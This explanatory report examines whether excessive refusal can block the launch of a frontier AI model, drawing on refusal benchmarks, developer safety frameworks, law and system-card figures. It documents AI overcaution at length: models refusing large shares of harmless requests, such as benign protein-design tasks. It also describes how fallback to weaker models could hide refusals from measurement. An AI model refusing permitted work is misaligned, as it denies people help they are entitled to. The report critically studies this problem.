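# Whether excessive refusal can block the launch of a frontier AI model

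## What over-refusal is and what makes a measurement block a launch

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system declines, blocks or downgrades a request it should have answered. The term applies mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with harmful tasks, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and many add filters that check requests and replies for the same purpose. Both measures also catch some harmless requests. For example, a model may refuse to tell a pharmacist which drug combinations are lethal, even though the pharmacist wants to keep patients from taking them.

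Before launching a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, developers measure over-refusal and the opposite error, in which the model helps with something harmful. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document released at launch that also explains their safety reasoning. Whether either error can block a launch depends on what the measurement counts and what the developer has committed to do about the result.

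### The two error rates

Every test request is either harmful or harmless, and the system either answers it properly or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | System answers | System refuses, blocks or downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A: harmful output | B: correct refusal |
| Harmless request | C: correct answer | D: over-refusal |

The harmful-output rate is the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives an answer it should have withheld. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

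Harmful-output rate = A / (A + B)

Over-refusal rate = D / (C + D)

Over-refusal and under-refusal rates have different denominators, and they need to. If a tester divided over-refusals by all requests, adding harmful requests to the test set would lower the rate even though the model hadn't changed. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than just write replies), divides over-refusals by the number of cases where the agent should have gone ahead, and under-refusals by the number where it should have held back. The models' over-refusal rate was 28.1% and their under-refusal rate was 1.0%. Plain accuracy would have hidden this difference, since a system that always went ahead would have scored 52.8% on the same benchmark while missing every case that called for a stop.

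Rates also don't show how many requests are affected. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. With a harmful-output rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 2%, it will give 50 harmful answers and refuse 19,980 harmless requests. Which is worse depends on what the 50 answers contained, and neither rate measures that.

### How testers measure over-refusal

Models seldom refuse ordinary requests, so a random sample would show very little about over-refusal. Testers instead write harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (close a computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answers everything would earn a perfect score. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated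 the writing. One language model wrote harmful requests and reworded them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and the team added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

A refusal rate means little unless the test is named. The hard subset consists of prompts that at least three leading models had already refused, so high rates on it partly reflect how the prompts were selected. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. The rate also depends on whether partial refusals count. When Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with its original instructions, it refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part, for instance by scolding the user and then answering anyway. Counting both gives an over-refusal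 rate of 59.6%.

The "harmless" prompts are not all harmless either. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the reworded prompts were still toxic, about 1.8% of those that survived the vote would be toxic. A model that refused 1.8% of such a set might have refused only the toxic prompts, yet it would exceed a 1% limit.

Older tests have also become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the top for it to separate them. The lab's *HarmBench* page gives the same status to a well-known set of 400 harmful requests. A launch limit based on either test would probably stop very few new models from the leading developers. Some newer tests focus on one field and drop the assumption that a reply must be either an answer or a refusal, which Cui and colleagues themselves called "a false binary". *Health-ORSC-Bench*,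 by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, also scores whether a model gives safe, general guidance on a borderline medical question instead of refusing.

### Where a refusal comes from

A user who gets no answer usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a safety classifier blocked the exchange. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers, and it can block an exchange regardless of what the model would have written. A harmless request that the classifier flags is a false positive, and the number of false positives depends largely on the threshold the developer chooses. Some services fall back to a less capable model when a request is flagged, so the user gets a poorer answer instead of a refusal.

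Most published refusal figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by a provider's classifier. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated the two in tests run in August 2026. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only when two other models, acting as judges, both labelled it one, and logged classifier blocks separately. The distinction matters to anyone trying to lower the rate, because retraining a model to be more forthcoming doesn't remove a separate classifier's blocks.

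Filters can interrupt work unrelated to safety testing. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, the provider's content filter ended 3,696 responses, all from four Claude models. The researchers had to count these as refusals and check that excluding the four models did not change their conclusions.

Fallback is the hardest of the three to count. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a scoring method that searches each reply for stock refusal phrases. A weaker model's answer contains no such phrase, so this method would count a downgraded request as a success. A developer could therefore lower its measured over-refusal rate by replacing refusals with fallback.

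### Why both rates are needed

A model that refuses every request never produces harmful output, but it is useless. Real models have shown a milder form of this problem. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, all now old, and found that those that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings are identical). Developers seemed to be accepting over-refusal in exchange for safety.

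More recent evidence shows that over-refusal varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions that differed only in the protein. One task, for example, asks for a molecule that binds to a common human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin controlled by US law in the "dual-use" version (useful for both research and harm). A separate control set held 15 plainly harmful requests. The team expected any well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these, and eight models did.

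| Model | Developer | Refusal of clearly dangerous requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 96% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 100% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 100% | 76.6% |
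| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 100% | 91.5% |

These models are practically indistinguishable on dangerous requests, but their refusals of benign requests range from few enough for a usable research assistant to nine in ten. The most instructive comparison for launches is between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Both refused every dual-use request, but Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often. A developer that tracked only dual-use refusals would have missed that increase.

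Combining the two errors into one score does not solve the problem, because a limit on that score alone would let a low over-refusal rate offset a high harmful-output rate, or the reverse. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on requests that should be refused minus the refusal rate on benign ones. When the dual-use requests are treated as the ones that should be refused, Grok 4.20 scores 0.787 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.677, even though Grok let through 18.3% of the dual-use requests and Sonnet let through none. Whether Grok is the better model depends on how many of those requests were really dangerous, and the benchmark can't show this because it has no expert judgement on each one.

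These figures need some care because the team works at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and used only 15 control requests. The tests went through each developer's public service or a reseller's, so they measure the model and its filters together. They also used one neutral set of instructions. When the team tried other instructions on five of the models, including an order to refuse when in doubt, results for the three models from outside Anthropic changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points. A limit on over-refusal therefore has to specify the test instructions as well as the number.

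### From release candidate to launch

Developers organise their releases differently but follow a similar general path, and OpenAI has described parts of its own review publicly. Training produces a release candidate, which is a version of the model that the developer is considering for launch. Automated tests come early because they are cheap and fast enough to run on every candidate. Expert trials follow, in which specialists use the candidate for their own kind of work and notice things that no benchmark covers. Safety testers try to get dangerous help from it, often with tricks that an ordinary user would not attempt. The developer may then give the candidate to a small group of real users and monitor what they do and what they complain about. Finally, someone with authority reviews the results and either approves the launch or sends the candidate back. These steps overlap, and a developer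 may repeat them several times.

Over-refusal can turn up at any point on this path. What matters for a launch is whether anything has to happen when it does.

Engineers who build applications on top of language models have published strict rules for releases. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets minimum scores for each new version, including 95% on safety and 80% on task completion, and software makes the release decision from the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026) requires a passing score on every dimension, because a system could fail on one and still have a passing average. It says that setting the threshold turns a commitment into "a number somebody has to defend". For the same reason, *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) has a "hard block", which stops a release for certain defects regardless of the overall score. These papers aren't evidence of how frontier developers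 behave, but they show that a blocking rule is ordinary engineering, which a developer could apply to over-refusal if it wanted to.

### Five levels and four questions

A developer can put a measurement to five uses, and only the last one blocks a launch.

| Level | What the developer does | What follows from a bad figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Prints the figure, usually in the system card | Readers find out |
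| 2. Tracked against the last model | Compares it with the previous release | Someone may investigate |
| 3. Training target | Trains the candidate to improve it | More training, if time allows |
| 4. Weighed at sign-off | Considers it together with everything else | A delay, if the decision-makers choose one |
| 5. Blocking criterion | Fixes a limit beforehand | No launch, unless someone with authority waives the limit |

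A measurement below the fifth level is a tracked metric, which the developer reports or watches but which does not stop a launch by itself. Measurements do not necessarily move through the levels in order. A developer may train hard against over-refusal and never publish a figure, or publish one every time and do nothing about it. A number in a system card is therefore weak evidence of any higher level, and a missing number does not rule out a higher level.

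*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) is the closest published match to this scheme, though it concerns systems that answer from a store of documents. It gives each metric a mode of "observe", "review" or "block". A failure in "observe" mode goes into the report but doesn't affect the decision, a failure in "review" mode sends the case to a person, and a failure in "block" mode stops the case. Certain failures, such as leaking personal data, stop the case whatever mode the operator has chosen.

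Companies rarely label their measurements so neatly. Four questions help to place one from public evidence:

1. Did the developer set the limit before it saw the results?
2. What happens when a candidate misses the limit?
3. Who may waive it?
4. Has it ever stopped anything?

The limit should be set before the candidate is tested, because a limit chosen afterwards can always be one that the candidate passes. Missing it should also affect the launch date. "We aim for under 5%" has no such consequence, so it is a training target. The rule can allow waivers, as most serious rules do, but a named person or body should grant them and keep a record. If the team that wants to launch can grant its own waivers, the measurement is just one factor it considers at sign-off.

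A record of past stops is supporting evidence, not part of the definition. A rule may never have stopped a launch because every team made sure to pass it, or because the limit was too loose to matter, and an outsider often cannot tell which. A documented stop is much stronger evidence than a stated rule, if the limit caused the stop. The same questions apply to the harmful-output rate, and it would be a mistake to put it at the fifth level because of its reputation.

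Over-refusal blocks a model's launch only when the developer holds back the model itself, so that nobody outside the company can use it. The developer may instead launch the model but hold back one product feature, such as control of a web browser, or launch it and change or withdraw a safety classifier that blocks too much. News reports might describe any of these as a delay over refusals.

### An invented example

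Suppose a developer tests a release candidate on 2,000 harmless requests about medicine, chemistry and computer security. The model now on sale refuses 80 of them, or 4%. The candidate refuses 180, or 9%.

The model launches on the planned day whether the developer only publishes the measurement or also compares it with the last model's. In the first case, the developer reports 9% in the system card. In the second, someone also sees that the rate has more than doubled, traces the rise to a batch of training examples about chemistry, and files a report.

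If over-refusal is a training target, the team adds harmless chemistry questions with good answers to the training data and retrains the model. The new candidate refuses 6% of harmless questions. The developer launches it when the deadline arrives, because nobody had set a maximum refusal rate.

At a company that weighs the measurement at sign-off, the head of product shows a launch committee the original 9% alongside better coding scores and a lower harmful-output rate, and the committee approves the launch. A more cautious committee might have waited a month. To outsiders, that delay would look the same as one required by a blocking rule, but it would be a judgement that the same people could make differently next time.

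A criterion can block a launch only if it was written down before the test. For example, a policy adopted three months earlier might forbid the launch of any candidate model that leaves more than 5% of 2,000 test requests unanswered, and let only the chief executive waive the limit, in writing. If a candidate leaves 9% unanswered, the launch stops until a candidate passes or the chief executive signs a waiver.

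Now suppose the safety classifier had blocked 120 of the 180 requests and the model had declined the other 60. The developer raises the classifier's threshold, the blocks fall to 30, and the total drops to 90 requests, or 4.5%. The candidate passes the same afternoon without retraining. The rule worked as written, but the problem it caught was a classifier setting, not the model. The developer must now rerun the harmful requests, because a looser classifier may let more of them through.

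## Release conditions in company safety frameworks and in law

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do about models that could help cause a catastrophe. Any written criterion for blocking a launch is likely to be there. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five have set conditions on releasing dangerous models, but none of those conditions limits over-refusal.

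### xAI's limit on restricted answers

The clearest numerical condition comes from xAI, the maker of the Grok models. xAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built a private test of benign and restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 5% of the restricted queries before deployment. xAI set this limit on harmful output in advance and made deployment depend on it, as a blocking criterion requires.

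xAI set no limit on refusals of the benign queries, although they belonged to the same test. A model that refused everything would have passed with a perfect score. Suppose the test had 500 queries of each kind, and a candidate answered 30 of the restricted ones, or 6%. It fails. xAI then tightens a filter, and the candidate answers only 20, or 4%, but it now refuses 100 benign queries instead of 25. Its over-refusal rate has risen from 5% to 20%, and it passes.

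xAI may not have treated its thresholds as firm limits. It had already published quantitative thresholds in August 2025, in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not said whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. The critic also objected to how xAI handled another threshold, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. xAI argued that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because it intended the model for coding, but the threshold had no exception for coding models. If a developer can decide after a test that the limit doesn't matter, the result is only one factor in the decision to release.

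xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits the 1-in-20 limit. xAI now commits to release a model only if it judges the model's "systemic risks" (an EU term for large-scale harms) acceptable. It considers test results, expert attempts to misuse the model, safety margins and the reliability of the tests. If it isn't satisfied, it may restrict some features to trusted users or repeat the assessment. Release is still conditional, but outsiders no longer have a figure to check.

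The new wording could also produce more refusals. In 2025, xAI trained its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. In 2026, xAI changed this to "criminal or dual-use activity", and dual-use work includes much ordinary biology and computer security. The 2026 framework also omits a 2025 provision that let xAI make exceptions for information anyone could easily find online. xAI lists "cyber refusals" among its measurements but sets no maximum for them.

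### Anthropic's move away from fixed conditions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a firmer rule about deployment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below certain danger thresholds. It also allowed deployment of a model that had crossed a threshold, once the company had put the required safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until it could.

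Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is looser. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

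Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks. The reports don't follow the launch schedule, so a new model doesn't have to wait for one, but Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties also include approving relevant deployment decisions.

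Anthropic has a duty to delay a model only in narrow circumstances. The model must be "highly capable", which means roughly that it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI-driven research has doubled the pace of AI progress. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
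- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic can still stop a launch in other cases, since the update log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. But this option is not a blocking criterion, because Anthropic can decline to use it without consequence. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. That isn't evidence of a delayed launch, since parts of the policy call only for reports or stronger safeguards.

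*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the rewrite qualified support. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The same reasoning would apply to a limit on refusals, because a strict limit has little value if the company would drop it as soon as a competitor launched.

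Anthropic's policy sets no maximum rate of harmful outputs and no limit on over-refusal. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, and to apply them to more uses if models become able to help create novel weapons. It could reduce false positives without breaking that promise, but it hasn't committed to doing so. It allows trusted users exemptions from its safety classifiers, which helps some of the researchers whose work the classifiers would otherwise block.

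Over-refusal could also affect a launch decision through the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A model that refuses too many biology questions has smaller benefits for biologists. Anthropic could count that against a launch, but the policy doesn't require it to. When Anthropic described its planned safeguards in October 2024, it listed "balancing security and model utility" as a subject for further research.

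### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capabilities. Under version 2, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology or cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework defines the levels by what a model can do rather than by a percentage score.

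In September 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time, to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, if given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. If Astra had instead refused half of all harmless programming requests, that would not have triggered any such requirement.

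OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that much of the document dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept substantial overhead for safety, but the pressure for the rewrite came from dangerous capabilities and a security breach, not from refusals.

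It has also become harder to tell who inside OpenAI would argue for stopping a launch. The company disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams, according to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The report says OpenAI also uses a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release. Its section on public release is about misuse and misalignment.

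Google DeepMind and Meta have set similar conditions. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available only after an internal governance body approves a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. In its Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), Meta commits not to release a model it rates as high-risk until it has reduced the risk to moderate, and to stop developing a model it rates as critical. Both companies' conditions rely on judgement rather than numerical limits, and neither company pairs them with a limit on refusals.

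### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess their systemic risks and reduce those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to launch a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and xAI has copied this condition into its framework. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the condition has more force than a company's promise.

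This would be difficult to turn into a limit on refusals. The main risks xAI takes from the Code are weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Severe harm to fundamental rights can also count, so a lawyer might argue that a model that refused medical questions about one ethnic group posed a systemic risk. That argument would rest on discrimination, so it would almost certainly not cover a model whose over-refusal rate rose from 4% to 9% for everyone.

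California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. According to *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Only the pre-release report directly affects a launch, because a developer can't lawfully release the model without posting it, but the report doesn't have to show good results.

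The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes over-refusal. As xAI quotes it, the definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A refusal would not meet this second requirement even if it led to many deaths, for example by withholding medical advice in an epidemic.

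Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which are also the focus of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures.

Legislators have considered stronger rules. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group to develop a new policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition, also based on the risk of harm, in its RAISE Act in 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

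Calls for regulation have the same focus. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for AI legislation. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". A government can also act against a single model, as the US government did when it suspended Claude Fable 5.

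### Principles that count refusal as a cost

Anthropic and OpenAI do say that refusals have downsides, but in documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to shape Claude's values, says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, asks models to assume good intentions and avoid needless refusals.

These principles describe how a model should treat a request, but they don't set a launch condition, which would specify what the company does when a model has treated thousands of requests badly. To make its principle a blocking criterion, Anthropic would have to choose a set of harmless requests, set a maximum refusal rate and decide who could waive that limit. Until then, it can believe that over-refusal is wrong and still launch a model that refuses 9% of harmless requests.

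Principles matter most during training, when developers can use them to decide which answers to reward. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its development records for training data and processes that conflict with Claude's constitution. The search might find training examples that teach Claude to refuse too readily, which Anthropic could then correct. But the plan doesn't require Anthropic to hold back a model that already refuses too readily.

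### The conditions compared

The table uses the five levels: (1) published, (2) tracked against the last model, (3) training target, (4) weighed at sign-off, and (5) blocking criterion. "5, by judgement" means that a model must meet a condition before launch, but the developer judges whether it does without a fixed numerical threshold. The last two columns show the highest level that each document supports.

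| Document | What can hold back a release | Numerical limit? | Who decides | Catastrophic harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Dangerous capability without the required safeguards or adequate interim measures | No | Anthropic | 5, by judgement | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Unacceptable risk; a duty to delay in two narrow cases | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 4; 5, by judgement, in the two cases | None |
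| xAI, December 2025 | Answers to 5% or more of restricted queries | Yes | xAI | 5 on paper | None, despite benign queries in the test |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unacceptable systemic risk | No | xAI | 5, by judgement | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | No | OpenAI's leadership | 5, by judgement | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Dangerous capability without an approved safety case | No | Internal governance body | 5, by judgement | None |
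| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | No | Meta's senior leadership | 5, by judgement | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unacceptable systemic risk | No | The developer; the Commission can intervene | 5, by judgement | None |
| California's SB 53 | No published report | No | State law | 1, by law | None |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Nothing | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 |

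### How much the silence proves

"None" in the last column means that the document contains no commitment about over-refusal, but the company may have one elsewhere. Anthropic says that its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and isn't meant to be comprehensive. The policy also sets no minimum score for coding ability, though Anthropic would be unlikely to launch a new Claude model that couldn't write code.

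The frameworks also don't address most ordinary harmful output, such as insults or help with petty fraud. A developer could therefore miss its internal targets for both over-refusal and ordinary harmful output and still satisfy its framework. The frameworks focus on catastrophic harm, so they don't support the common assumption that harmful-output rates in general block launches while over-refusal rates do not.

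If a developer's safety framework doesn't mention a limit on refusals, that is only weak evidence that the developer has no such limit. As a rough calculation, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has an internal limit on refusals, and that a developer with one would leave it out of a document about catastrophes 95% of the time. Finding no mention of a limit should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 19%.

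The lack of a stated refusal limit in xAI's 2025 framework is more informative, because xAI had an obvious reason to mention one. It described a test that contained benign queries but gave a limit only for the restricted ones. If a company with a refusal limit would omit it there half the time, the same 20% probability that such a limit exists falls to about 11%. These percentages are invented, and xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

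It is also hard to infer how often a model refuses from the lack of a refusal limit in its developer's framework. Neither xAI's nor Anthropic's framework capped refusals, but in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design tests, Grok 4.20 refused few benign requests while Claude Opus 4.7 refused most. The difference must have come from something else, such as training, filters or a product decision.

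## Refusal and harm figures in system cards

A developer whose safety framework sets no limit on over-refusal may still set one in its system cards. The longest cards exceed 300 pages, but only a few of those pages are relevant here. A reader can check whether a limit appears beside the result on benign requests, and whether the developer uses that result to explain why it released the model. The same checks apply to the result on harmful requests.

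### A worked reading: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, describes one model offered under two names. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners without those safeguards.

Anthropic tested the model on harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the prompts through the API, which other companies use to build on Claude, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation). It also ran them on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, with a system prompt close to the one it planned to use at launch.

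| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 1.49% (± 0.14) |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.49% (± 0.07) |

Anthropic publishes the first row the other way round, as a "harmless response rate" of 96.94% on the API and 98.51% on claude.ai.

Anthropic states no maximum for either rate. The figures in brackets are error bars, which show how much chance in the choice of prompts might have affected the result. They could be mistaken for an allowed range.

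Anthropic says in the card's summary that it is releasing the model in two forms because of the model's powerful capabilities, and that the new classifiers let it offer Fable 5 safely to the public. It also reports the low over-refusal rate there, but as a finding and not as a reason to launch. Anthropic compares the rate with those of three earlier models, so the card supports the second of the five levels, a measurement tracked against the last model.

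### Four Claude models on one test

Anthropic revises its tests often, so figures from different cards are hard to compare. In June it reported that Fable 5 gave harmful help on 1.49% of harmful prompts on claude.ai. In September it reported 0.46% for the same model, while the over-refusal rate had risen from 0.49% to 0.59%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to the evaluations. Any limit on these rates would therefore have to specify a version of the test, or a developer could pass by updating the prompts.

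Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, avoids this problem by listing several recent models together.

| Model | Harmful output, API | Harmful output, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
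| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts on the API, but its harmful-output rate there was almost three-quarters higher than Fable 5's. The gap is too large to be chance, even with Fable 5.1's much wider error bar (± 0.73 points). Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts beside these tables. If the error bars are ordinary 95% intervals and each response counts separately, Fable 5's harmful-output rate is based on about 26,000 responses and Fable 5.1's on about 3,600.

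The table also shows that with the system prompt on claude.ai, Fable 5.1's harmful-output rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its over-refusal rate rose from zero to about one in 300 benign prompts.

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model rarely over-refused and that its harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs.

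### Increases in over-refusal that did not stop a launch

Claude Opus 4.5, launched in November 2025, refused 0.23% of benign prompts, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The extra refusals were mostly of prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

Some earlier changes were within the margin of error. Anthropic reported 0.08% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4 in its 2025 card, with error bars of 0.09 and 0.07 points. The later comparison gives 0.13% for Opus 4.1, which is another reason to compare figures only within one card.

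Sonnet 5 is a clearer case, because Anthropic released it knowing that it over-refused more often than Sonnet 4.6 when working as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 also refused malicious requests much more reliably in that setting.

Mythos 5's results changed in the opposite direction on the same kind of test. Anthropic gave it 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 benign or dual-use requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each ten times.

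| Model | Helped with malicious requests | Failed to help with benign and dual-use requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23.40% | 2.67% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.59% | 8.88% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.76% | 5.16% |
| Mythos 5 | 9.75% | 0.36% |

Mythos 5 almost never refused benign requests, but it helped with malicious ones about twice as often as Opus 4.8 did. Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than its predecessor, but also more benign ones. Anthropic launched both, so it evidently did not require every new model to match its predecessor on both kinds of error. Opus 5.5 went further than Mythos 5, helping with the most benign and dual-use security tasks and refusing the fewest malicious requests of the models Anthropic compared.

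Fable 5 also refused more political requests than other recent models. Most of the refused requests were for a one-sided persuasive essay or for Claude's own opinion. Anthropic reviewed the cases and found that the model often complied in part, for example by writing a short outline with counterarguments instead of the essay. Declining to take a side is arguably correct behaviour rather than over-refusal. Anthropic reported the increase and mentioned no attempt to reverse it before launch.

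### What a rate near zero leaves out

A model with an over-refusal rate as low as 0.01% on one test can have very different results on others. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi listed the model's 0.04% refusal rate on harmless requests with rich context as an improvement. But Opus 4.6 refused a third of the benign protein-design requests in RefusalBench, as the appliedscientific leaderboard for that benchmark also shows.

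Both figures can be right. Anthropic's benign prompts cover 16 policy areas, and the average across them would barely change if the model refused every question from one small group of scientists. RefusalBench covers only protein design, and its figures include blocks by providers' filters.

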